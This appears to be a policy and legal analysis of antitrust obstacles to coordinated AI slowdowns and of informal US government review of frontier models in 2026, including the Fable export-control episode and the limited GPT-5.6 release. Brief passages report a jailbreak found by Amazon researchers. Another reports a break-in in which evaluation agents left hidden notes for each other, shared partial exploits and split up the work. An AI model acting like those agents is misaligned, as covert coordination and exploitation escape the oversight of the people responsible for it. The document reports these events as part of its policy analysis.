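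A years-old promise in OpenAI's charter raises the same issue. The charter says that if another safety-conscious project comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI will "stop competing with and start assisting this project". In an earlier article, *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, Felstead (2026) argued that OpenAI could lawfully stop competing on its own. Assisting the other project is legally riskier, because the two would work out the details in "case-by-case agreements", which could amount to a deal between competitors to restrict output. The risk is remote for now, since the charter doesn't define what counts as safety-conscious or close.

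Anthropic's decision to put off pretraining its next model until January looks lawful if the company made it alone. Rivals can lawfully respond to the announcement by waiting too, since parallel conduct without an agreement does not violate section 1. Felstead notes that a statute requiring developers to stop at set capability thresholds would also largely remove the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a legal mandate are not conspiring. Antitrust risk is therefore lowest for uncoordinated restraint, which the race makes unlikely, and for restraint required by a licensing law, which Congress has not passed. The risk is highest for private agreements, which a pseudo-licensing regime would depend on.

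### *Buist v. Anthropic*

The first lawsuit came six days after Amodei published his essay. On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, in the federal court for the Northern District of California. Levine (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*, describes a complaint with a single count under section 1. The plaintiffs allege that the four companies agreed to slow the improvement of their competing products, and that this restrains output and quality. They want to represent a nationwide class of paying subscribers, and they ask for triple damages, an injunction and a jury trial.

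The plaintiffs' theory of harm is unusual because no price has gone up. They argue that subscribers pay for future improvements as well as today's model, so slower improvement at the same monthly fee is a "quality-adjusted overcharge". Suppose competition would have given a subscriber a model worth $30 a month to them by next summer, and the slowdown gives them one worth $25. The plaintiffs would count the $5 difference as a loss, and the companies would owe $15 for each month because antitrust damages are tripled. But the plaintiffs would have to prove what the faster model would have been like, and they concede that the effect has not yet shown up in any product on sale.

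The evidence for an agreement is mostly public. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer, citing his statement that coordination would let companies slow down "without sacrificing commercial advantage". They treat the replies from Musk, Altman and Hassabis later that day as acceptances. They also cite Altman's remark two days later that AI progress "should be slower than it otherwise could be".

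*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) calls the request for a waiver "the spine of the case". Amodei wrote that a waiver would be needed, and Altman then wrote that OpenAI did not need to wait for one. The plaintiffs cite the request as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating, and Altman's reply as evidence that they meant to go ahead regardless. They do not allege that the safety concerns are fake, and under the per se rule they would not have to. If a court accepts their reasoning about the request, other companies will have good reason not to ask for permission in public.

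The public statements seem rather weak as proof of an agreement. The Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that plaintiffs must allege facts that plausibly suggest an agreement, and that parallel conduct alone is not enough. Altman made the only specific promise in the three replies, which was to admit outside evaluators, and OpenAI can do that without anyone else's consent. None of the four executives named a rate of progress, a date or a model.

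The plaintiffs' allegations about private meetings are potentially more serious. They say that a working group of company representatives had been meeting regularly since July. On 15 September Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Supreme Court decisions from the 1960s protect competitors who jointly lobby the government, even for rules that would reduce competition. The plaintiffs say they do not object to the companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption. But those decisions would not protect discussions about when to train or release the next model. If the case survives a motion to dismiss, the plaintiffs can demand the group's emails and notes.

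At the start of October, all four companies had received the complaint but none had answered it. Their responses were due on 14 and 15 October, and the court set the first case conference for 23 December. As of Levine's October update, no court had certified a class, and the parties had not settled.

### What the government could offer

The government could permit coordination in at least five ways, and the differences between them matter a great deal to a company that fears a case like *Buist*.

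| Form of permission | Who grants it | What it could cover | Does it stop private suits? | Does it stop state suits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency guidelines | Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Whole types of collaboration | No | No |
| Business review letter | Justice Department | One plan, as the companies describe it | No | No |
| Agreement under section 708 of the Defense Production Act | The President starts the process; a designated official and the Attorney General must approve | A specific agreement that serves national defence | Gives companies a defence | Gives companies a defence |
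| New statutory exemption | Congress | Whatever Congress writes into it | **Yes, if Congress says so** | Only if Congress overrides state law |
| Encouragement | The President alone | Nothing, legally | No | No |

The two federal antitrust agencies issue guidelines explaining how they intend to apply the law. Their 2000 guidelines on collaborations among competitors described "safety zones" for projects unlikely to harm competition, but the agencies withdrew those guidelines in December 2024. Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, voted against the withdrawal. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, has urged the agencies to cover AI safety in a replacement. The agencies were still working on a replacement in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). Felstead wants the new guidelines to say when a pause gets the rule of reason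 rather than the per se rule. That would probably influence judges but would not bind them.

Companies can seek a business review letter by describing a plan to the Justice Department, which may reply that it has "no present intention" of challenging the plan. According to Morrison Foerster's *Better to Ask for Permission or Roll the Enforcement Dice?*, the department issued more than 150 of these letters between 1991 and 2021, then stopped, and revived the programme on 8 July 2026. The companies must hand over all relevant data. The letter covers only the facts they disclosed and the department's intentions at the time, and it does not stop private plaintiffs from suing.

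Time is also a problem. The department used to take three to six months to answer and now has fewer staff. If Amodei is right about the US lead over China, companies could spend half of that lead waiting for a letter about a pause that might last six weeks. But the department can move faster if it wants to. In March 2020, it promised to answer pandemic-related requests within seven days of receiving the necessary information.

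#### An agreement in the name of national defence

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act would give much stronger protection without a new law. It lets the President bring companies together to make a voluntary agreement when conditions may pose a direct threat to national defence, which the Act defines broadly enough to include protecting critical infrastructure. Most of the Act's powers lapse unless Congress renews them, but section 708 is exempt from the expiry clause.

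The official who will run the agreement must certify in writing that it is necessary. The Attorney General must consult the FTC's chair and find that no option less harmful to competition could reasonably achieve the agreement's purpose. Government officials attend the meetings, and the companies must keep records for the antitrust agencies to inspect. Companies that follow the rules get a defence against civil and criminal antitrust cases, including cases under similar state laws, but they have to prove that they qualify for it. Each agreement expires after five years unless the government renews it.

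Voluntary agreements under section 708 of the Defense Production Act are the closest thing in existing law to a pseudo-licensing regime. The government helps to write the terms and supervises the companies, but nobody has to join. Successive governments have used section 708 to arrange for commercial ships and tankers in wartime, and in 2020 to coordinate the supply of medical equipment. These agreements were meant to produce more of something the country needed. An agreement to produce less, or to produce it later, would be new, and somebody would surely challenge the claim that it served national defence. The Hugging Face break-in makes that claim easier to defend than it would have been a year earlier. The larger obstacle is that the President has to start the process, and Fortune reports that President Trump has called efforts to limit the technology part of a "conspiracy".

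#### An exemption from Congress

Congress has protected some kinds of collaboration before. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge joint research ventures under the rule of reason, and limits damages to the actual loss rather than three times as much. It could cover companies that test each other's models. But the Act expressly excludes agreements that restrict output, so it would not help with a pause. Felstead suggests amending it to allow output limits that companies can tie to a specific risk, such as a newly discovered dangerous capability, under a public process with a time limit. A 2015 cybersecurity law goes further and exempts companies from antitrust liability when they exchange information about cyber threats, but it covers only that exchange, so it too would be of little use for a pause.

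In July 2026 Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act. The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026) from Schiff's office presents the bill mainly as a response to distillation, in which Chinese companies copy American models by training on their outputs. The bill would create an affirmative defence for developers who work together in good faith, exclusively to address a covered AI security risk. A developer could still be sued, and would have to raise the defence in court and show that it applies.

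According to PolicyRisk's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, the bill also covers "limited delays or restrictions" to deal with defined security risks. Companies would have to notify the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division in writing, and courts could stop conduct that harmed competition or made the security risks worse. A short joint hold after a dangerous test result might qualify. A general limit on how fast the companies improve their models probably would not, because it would be neither limited nor tied to a defined risk. AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026) lists the bill's introduction on 23 July as its only recorded action. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported in September that senators had also sought to put an AI antitrust exemption into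 the defence bill.

#### Encouragement from the President

The President could also simply ask the companies to slow down, or praise them for it. The closest precedent is *Consumers Union v. Kissinger* (1974). Starting in 1968, the State Department persuaded steel producers in Japan and Western Europe to limit their exports to the United States. The producers sent letters stating what they intended to ship, though no statute required them to. Consumers Union, the publisher of *Consumer Reports*, sued both the officials and the producers.

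The consumer group claimed that the producers had broken antitrust law, but dropped that claim before the courts ruled. The trial judge nonetheless declared that the President had no power to exempt the arrangement from the antitrust laws. In 1974 the federal appeals court in Washington held, over one dissent, that the executive branch had been free to seek the letters. It threw out the trial judge's antitrust declaration because the group had dropped the claim.

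Both sides of an argument can often use the decision, because it allows a president to ask for restraint but does not establish that companies may safely agree to it. Congress evidently thought that a government request alone might not protect companies, because in the Trade Act of 1974 it shielded the steel producers from federal and state antitrust liability for what they had already done at the State Department's request.

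An older Supreme Court decision, *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), is even less favourable. Oil companies argued that federal officials had known of their scheme to prop up gasoline prices and had tacitly approved it. The Court held that this gave them no immunity, because Congress had provided a formal way to obtain it under the industry codes of the 1930s and the companies had not used it. The same reasoning could apply to AI companies that relied on informal White House approval when section 708 was available.

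Presidential support would still help in practice, because the Justice Department is unlikely to prosecute companies for doing what the President asked. But this protection might end with the administration. Private plaintiffs generally have four years to sue for damages and federal prosecutors have five years to bring charges, so companies that agreed to slow down in 2026 could face a case under the next president. American permission also can't bind foreign regulators. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* suggests that Europe's top enforcer sees competition among AI companies as one way to reduce risk.

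### Should the companies get a waiver?

The government does not appear to have granted AI companies an antitrust waiver or exemption. In September the plaintiffs in *Buist* stated that no waiver existed and that Congress had enacted no exemption. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies had asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow down together and, as its headline indicates, the administration criticized the request. The September accord commits its signatories to internal controls and audits, which do not need an exemption.

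Supporters of a safe harbour, meaning a defined set of activities that the law protects, worry mostly that companies won't cooperate in the first place. The International Center for Law & Economics argues that legal uncertainty does the most damage when companies narrow or abandon projects before anyone can challenge them. Its example is a 2025 exercise in which OpenAI and Anthropic tested the safety of each other's models, but only those already released. Felstead had suggested that fear of regulators might explain this limit, though a company has many other reasons not to show a rival its unreleased model. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) supports the Schiff and Banks bill as a way to keep antitrust law from deterring legitimate security work. Senator Banks's office (2026) quotes Sunny Gandhi of the advocacy group Encode AI, who argues that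 once the legal risk is gone, companies "lose the excuse for staying silent".

Many antitrust specialists think existing law is good enough. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked a panel of experts about an exemption in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed one but would welcome guidance from the agencies. One recommended business review letters, if the replies were prompt. Another thought a standard-setting organisation could deal with safety under the present rules. Miller likewise argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that the companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

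This view is convincing for shared tests, incident reports and common security standards, which cover a large part of what Amodei asked for, but much less convincing for a pause. The experts who trust the rule of reason assume that a court would apply it, which is uncertain. One of the Chamber's own contributors warned that the *Professional Engineers* decision may prevent agencies and courts from weighing safety against competition at all.

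The third group thinks the companies are using safety as a cover. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption "a ruse". Ferguson, the FTC chair who had opposed scrapping the old guidelines, doubted the companies' sincerity in asking for safety regulation and antitrust exemptions at the same time, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. ProMarket warned that even a defensive coalition of AI companies could become "a front for an illegal cartel". One of the Chamber's experts said industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

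This objection is worth taking seriously even if everyone who negotiates an agreement is honestly afraid of the technology. Training a frontier model is extremely expensive, so companies that agree to train new ones less often save a lot of money and can earn revenue from each model for longer. If they all slow down by the same amount, the leader stays in the lead. They would also learn a good deal about each other's plans.

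Whether an agreement to slow AI development protects the incumbents depends largely on how it treats outsiders. If anyone else may train a rival model in the meantime, the slowdown helps those competitors at the signatories' expense. The signatories could prevent this by persuading chip makers and cloud companies to refuse service to non-signatories, but that would also close the market to new competitors. Courts call this a group boycott, and they have sometimes held such boycotts illegal per se. Refusing service to outsiders would do the most to make a voluntary regime work like a licensing system, but it is also the measure that most needs an antitrust waiver and that a government should be slowest to approve.

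Felstead favours a legal route for safety cooperation but does not want to give AI companies a general exemption. For an output limit to be lawful, he says, companies must be able to link it to a specific risk, the process must be open to view, and the limit must expire and be subject to review. To keep incumbents from benefiting, it also seems necessary that any developer that meets the safety terms can join, and that someone other than the signatories decides when a hold ends. An agreement under section 708 could include all of these conditions, since the government has to approve the terms. A business review letter could describe them but not enforce them. With only a president's encouragement, the companies would decide whether to adopt them.

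## Government review and pressure without a licensing law

Companies that agree with one another to slow down need antitrust protection, but a company that holds back a model at the government's request largely avoids this problem because it has promised its rivals nothing. The US government dealt with Anthropic and OpenAI separately in this way in the summer of 2026, keeping Anthropic's newest public model off the market for 18 days and delaying the general release of OpenAI's by 13 days. Congress had passed no licensing law, and the President had just signed an order disclaiming any licensing requirement.

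### Testing by agreement

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department, tests frontier models under voluntary agreements with developers. OpenAI and Anthropic were the first to sign, in August 2024. CAISI has since renegotiated their agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Google, Microsoft and xAI joined on 5 May 2026.

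By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give the testers a version with its safeguards reduced or removed, so that the testers can see what the model could do for someone who had bypassed them. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

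This access is substantial, and a licensing authority would want much the same. But CAISI can't stop a release, however alarming its test results. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public reporting of the tests, and that some frontier companies had no agreement at all. Meta still had no agreement in June, when the White House publicly urged it to submit its models (Hale, *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*, 2026).

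### The executive order of June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company let only selected partners use it. The White House responded with the executive order of 2 June. The order, published in the Federal Register, gave agencies 60 days to set up a test for such models and a procedure for reviewing them.

A model becomes a "covered frontier model" if it scores above a certain threshold on a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and defends government networks, decides which models qualify after consulting other officials. Ropes & Gray, a law firm, warned that developers may not know in advance whether their models meet the threshold, and that nobody outside government will be able to comment on the criteria. Because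 the benchmark covers only hacking, a model that could help design a pathogen but was mediocre at cyberattacks would not qualify.

The procedure is voluntary. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. These partners get the model early so they can use it to protect critical infrastructure. The government reportedly considered a 90-day period but shortened it after lobbying, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

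The disclaimer in Section 3(c) of the order provides that nothing in the section "shall be construed to authorize" a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for developing or releasing AI models. A White House official later cited the order as a bar on mandatory licensing, but the clause means only that this part of the order gives agencies no new power to license models. Section 5 preserves agencies' existing legal powers, including control over exports, and prevents companies from suing to enforce the order. The Commerce Department therefore probably did not violate the order when it imposed a licence requirement on Anthropic ten days later, even though most readers would have thought the order ruled this out.

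### The unpublished framework

The administration finished the detailed framework by its deadline at the start of August, an official told Axios (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August, White House staff went through the final version with a larger group of companies but did not publish it. It was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know, including which models the framework covers and whether companies may share those models with foreign governments.

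Most of what is known comes from people who attended the August briefings. They told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the framework applies to closed models (those whose developers keep the weights to themselves) that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". Officials from several agencies review the models, and they encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to public release. During the review, companies must store the model in a high-security environment and log who uses it.

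The framework excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download, so it leaves out the Chinese models that worry Washington most. The government also has little leverage over their developers, because the framework depends on companies wanting to stay in the government's "good graces", according to a source quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). The exclusion may not last, as by 13 August the White House was preparing to bring powerful open models into the testing programme, according to PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models Back* (2026).

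### Eighteen days without Fable

The government had already shown in June how much pressure it could put on a company. On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners for defensive work. Anthropic had spent weeks testing Fable's safeguards with the US government and the UK's AI Security Institute. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the launch, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

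Three days later, on a Friday afternoon, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter. The company immediately needed a licence to export either model or to make it available to any foreign national, even one living in the United States or working for Anthropic. The letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for violations. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone within hours.

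Researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, and the government had learned of their report. Accounts differ on how serious it was. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks said that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the technique had turned up a few minor flaws that were already known. It later reported that several less capable models could find the same flaws. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, but every model Anthropic tried, including much weaker ones, could do that too.

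If Anthropic is right, the government took a product away from a very large number of people over something that other products already did. Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic is right, because the government has not published its evidence. Lutnick's letter gave a different reason, that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia might use the models.

The government restored access in stages. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos to a list of approved organisations, and reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable stayed offline. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable returned the next day.

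In return, Anthropic agreed to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to report malicious activity, according to a letter from Lutnick described by Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman for Reuters. The Commerce Department kept the right to impose a licence requirement again if circumstances changed or "should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments".

In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic commits to giving government testers earlier access to any future model that materially advances capabilities that matter for national security, and to that model's safeguards. The company also promises to notify officials of serious jailbreaks, set aside staff and computing power for joint research, and help write a voluntary standard for the industry. It trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocks the Amazon technique more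 than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless programming requests than before.

Anthropic is subject to a pseudo-licensing regime that covers only one company. No statute requires it to submit its next model for testing, but it has promised to do so and knows what the Commerce Department may do if it breaks the promise.

### The release of GPT-5.6

While Fable was still offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the upcoming release of GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI agreed and began a preview on 26 June, according to The Stack's *OpenAI releases our strongest model yet*, which cites a Bloomberg report that the preview had 20 partners.

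OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from people defending computer systems, among others. The company accepted the limits because it considered them the best way to reach a general release within weeks.

Lutnick had reportedly telephoned Altman to warn against a public release without prior approval, though this claim comes secondhand from Techopedia and deserves some caution. Even without a call, Altman had good reason to seek approval, because two weeks earlier the government had taken a rival's main product off the market in one evening.

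CAISI tested the model further while OpenAI's technical staff stayed in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #77*). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) on the lifting of the restrictions cited a source who said the administration had given the company a green light two days before the release. A White House official disputed this in the same article, saying that "No such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about release "rest entirely with the companies". A week earlier, Lutnick had described the Anthropic case differently, writing in a post that the Commerce Department had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5" (quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*).

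### Is using a hosted model an export?

The government's power over Anthropic came from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the regulations under it. Companies usually learn from public lists what they may not export. But the Commerce Department can also privately notify a company, through an "is informed" letter, that certain transactions now need a licence. The requirement applies immediately, and the department does not have to ask for public comment first.

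The department has sent such letters fairly often to companies selling chips and chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The letter to Anthropic was unprecedented in covering every foreign national. Lutnick also relied on a power over emerging technologies that, according to an export control expert whom Reuters consulted, the department had never used.

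The main legal doubt is whether anything was being exported. Suppose an engineer in Toronto types a question into Fable and gets an answer. The model stays on Anthropic's servers throughout. Rozenshtein, a law professor, distinguishes three things that the government might be trying to control here:

- The weights are the easiest to fit into export law, because they are the technology itself. Sending them to Canada would be an export. Handing them to a foreign employee in California would count as a "deemed export" to that employee's home country. But the engineer in Toronto never receives the weights.
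- Some of the model's answers might also qualify, if they contain information necessary to develop or use controlled items such as cyberattack tools. That theory would cover dangerous answers but not help with a spreadsheet.
- Access to the running model is what the letter actually restricted, and it has the weakest legal basis. Export controls have not traditionally applied to foreigners who use American software over the internet.

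Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains the third problem in detail. A deemed export requires somebody to "release" technology to a foreign person. The Commerce Department explained in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology is not a release unless it reveals the technology. The department has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules.

Its best reply is probably to point to distillation. If a Chinese company can copy much of a model's ability just by using it, access to the model starts to look like a slow transfer of the technology. But the regulations already deal with a similar case. They exclude object code, which computers run and people mostly can't read, from deemed exports, even though an expert can sometimes work back from it to the readable source code that programmers write.

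Congress also seems to have thought the existing law was insufficient. In January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled US technology remotely. The bill isn't conclusive evidence, since legislators sometimes pass a law just to remove doubt. But Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that a broad reading of the existing law could cover a wide range of dealings with foreigners that export law has never covered.

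Legion Legaltech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June and asked a federal court to strike down the letter. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, so the government could argue that there was nothing left to decide. Such a lawsuit is difficult anyway, because Congress exempted most decisions under the 2018 Act from the usual statute on judicial review of agencies. A challenger generally has to show that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, not just that it made a bad decision.

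A legally doubtful power can still be very effective if nobody challenges it. Anthropic risked criminal penalties if it ignored the letter and lost in court, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public. It negotiated and got its models back in less time than most lawsuits take to reach a first hearing.

### When a request becomes coercion

The *Kissinger* decision allowed the executive branch to ask companies for restraint. The Constitution limits how far an official can go beyond asking, at least where speech is involved.

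*Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963) concerned a Rhode Island commission that sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young people. The commission could not ban anything, but it reminded distributors that it could recommend prosecution, and police officers visited to ask what they had done about the lists. One distributor stopped selling the books. The Supreme Court held that this was censorship, even though the distributor was technically free to ignore the lists.

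The Court applied the same principle in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). The National Rifle Association alleged that Maria Vullo, New York's chief insurance regulator, had privately offered to be lenient with Lloyd's of London over unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The justices unanimously held that this, if true, violated the First Amendment. Officials may criticise a group and try to persuade others to avoid it, but may not threaten regulatory action to suppress its views.

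Courts have distinguished persuasion from coercion by looking at the official's tone, whether the official has regulatory authority over the company, whether the official mentioned adverse consequences, and whether the company understood the message as a threat. The evidence in OpenAI's case is mixed. In its public statement, OpenAI described a request and mentioned no threat. The Commerce Department's authority over hosted models was doubtful, but the department had just used it against Anthropic. If Lutnick did warn Altman against a release without approval, the case for coercion would be much stronger.

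AI companies would still face two difficulties in relying on *Vullo*. First, the decision protects speech, but the administration's stated concern was what the models could do to computer networks, so a court might well treat a delay for that reason as ordinary regulation of a dangerous product. Second, courts have not settled how far the First Amendment protects a model's outputs. A case brought by the mathematician Daniel Bernstein provides a precedent of sorts for software. In 1999 a federal appeals panel held that the export licensing rules for encryption source code were an unconstitutional restraint on speech. But the court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing.

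The First Amendment argument would be far stronger if officials made a release depend on a model's opinions. The Center for American Progress can easily imagine such demands being made in secret, because the administration has already issued an order against "woke AI". Five Democratic senators raised a related concern in a U.S. Senate letter (2026) of 3 August, which asked the administration what legal authority it had for the model changes it requested informally, particularly when it had raised the prospect of export controls.

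The other difficulty is finding a plaintiff. A company that gives in usually wants to stay on good terms with the government, and its customers may have trouble proving that the government caused their loss. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court dismissed a case about officials who had pressed social media companies to remove posts, because the people whose posts were removed could not show that the companies had acted under pressure rather than for their own reasons. The White House position that release decisions rest entirely with the companies would help the government defend such a case. Even a plaintiff who shows that the pressure was unlawful may get no money. In 2025 an appeals court held that Vullo was immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough at the time.

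### Does this amount to licensing?

The Center for American Progress argues that the administration has in effect created a licensing regime, because the government controls the standards models must meet, who gets them early, and when companies may release them. Critics on the right agree. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute called it a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" (quoted in Nolan, 2026: *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*). The administration maintains that all testing is voluntary and that nobody needs permission to release a model.

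The six functions of a licence help to sort out what is right in each account.

| Function | What the government did in 2026 | How close to a licence? |
|---|---|---|
| Defining whom the rules cover | The NSA director applies a secret threshold, and the framework leaves out open models | Partly |
| Setting the standard | Officials and Anthropic agreed in private on what would be enough for Fable | Not close |
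| Examining the applicant | CAISI tests models before release, often with safeguards reduced | **Very close** |
| Deciding | Lutnick blocked two models, and OpenAI waited for clearance | Close in practice, doubtful in law |
| Monitoring afterwards | Anthropic promised to report serious jailbreaks and malicious activity | Partly, and only by promise |
| Punishing or excluding | Lutnick threatened Anthropic with penalties under export law | Close for closed US models, useless for open Chinese ones |

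A private agreement among companies is weakest at deciding and punishing, two of the functions in which government pressure comes closest to a licence. Companies could contribute most to the standard, which is the government's weak point. Anthropic has begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily somebody could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. A low score for added capability might have kept Fable on the market.

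The White House claim that no permission is required was formally true of GPT-5.6, since OpenAI would not have broken any published rule by releasing the model to everyone on 26 June. But the claim does not fit the case of Fable. From 12 to 30 June, Anthropic needed a government licence to make that model available to foreigners, under threat of criminal penalties. The licensing requirement in that period was arguably more than "de facto".

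It is harder to call the arrangement a licensing *system*, because a system would apply the same rules to each company, and nobody outside the government can tell what the rules are. Rozenshtein mentions reports that the government had no plans to impose similar controls on other models with comparable cyber capabilities. The administration has the power to block a release when it chooses to, and companies that have seen it use that power will probably ask before they launch. Ropes & Gray had predicted in June that the voluntary process could become an expectation even if the government never used that power.

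### Release and access, but not training

In June, the government intervened only when companies were about to release a model or had just released one. Chatham House observes that restricting models just before release does not slow frontier development. While Fable was offline, Anthropic's American staff could lawfully keep using it and training its successor. OpenAI could do the same during its preview. A company waiting for clearance loses revenue but can still use the model in its research.

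The Hugging Face break-in shows how much the August framework leaves out. According to Nolan, OpenAI researchers traced the incident to early May, when agents evaluating an unreleased model began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. The agents later shared partial exploits and divided up the work. A company that followed the framework exactly would have had no reason to show the government that model in May, since officials had asked for models nearly ready for release.

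Some parts of the arrangement do apply at earlier stages. The order lets developers ask about models "under development", and CAISI has tested models that remain unreleased, but both depend on the developer volunteering. The August framework reportedly also limits employees' access to a model during the review. Nolan reads this as a limit on the company's own staff. If so, it would restrict internal use for at most 30 days, starting after the main training was over.

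Export law could disrupt training more directly. A licence requirement for a model's weights would prevent foreign employees from working with them, and the frontier labs employ many foreign researchers. Rozenshtein warns that this could exclude some of the people needed to fix the problem. The requirement would also slow projects according to the nationality of their staff rather than the danger of their models.

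The government review therefore does little to bring about the limits on the rate of progress that Amodei and others proposed in the autumn. A government that can hold back a finished product has some bargaining power over its developer, and could in principle demand a slower training schedule in return for clearance. There is no sign that officials asked for this in June. The administration's complaint was that Anthropic would not fix or withdraw a product.

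### Speed without published rules

The best argument for this kind of power is that it was available when the government wanted it. Mythos appeared in April, and Congress could not have written a licensing law by June. Lutnick's letter took effect within hours. The terms were also flexible, since Lutnick could restore selected organisations' access to Mythos for defensive work while Fable stayed offline. Two and a half weeks after the letter, Anthropic had a new safeguard and CAISI had tested it.

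A statute can also provide for emergencies. The Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX by emergency order in March 2019, and it has published procedures for returning an aircraft to service. The advantage of informal power is that the government can use it before the legislature has acted. This matters a great deal for a technology that changes as fast as AI, but the advantage should shrink once Congress has had time to legislate.

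Speed also makes mistakes more likely. Anthropic reports that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards on Fable and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If the government's own specialists thought well of the old safeguards, it would have been sensible to consult them before taking the model away from everyone, and a fixed procedure would probably have required it.

Secrecy is easier to justify for the NSA's benchmark than for the framework. If the NSA published the benchmark, developers could train a model to score just below the threshold, and foreign governments would learn something about what American testers can detect. That reasoning doesn't apply to the framework, which is not classified. When asked why the White House would not publish it, an official told The Next Web that being unclassified did not mean officials would "broadcast" it to everyone.

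Most of the companies that have read the framework are large. In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) reports that a coalition of groups from the left and right asked for the framework to be published, and that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. Smaller labs told Nolan that customers might start to prefer "government-approved" closed models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google helped shape the terms of the review, but a start-up that has never seen those terms can't plan for it.

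Officials who choose trusted partners can give out valuable access to new models. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that secretly gives the newest model to the Republican National Committee before an election and withholds it from the Democrats, or delays one company's release to help a competitor in which the president's family has invested. No published rule would prevent either of these hypothetical cases.

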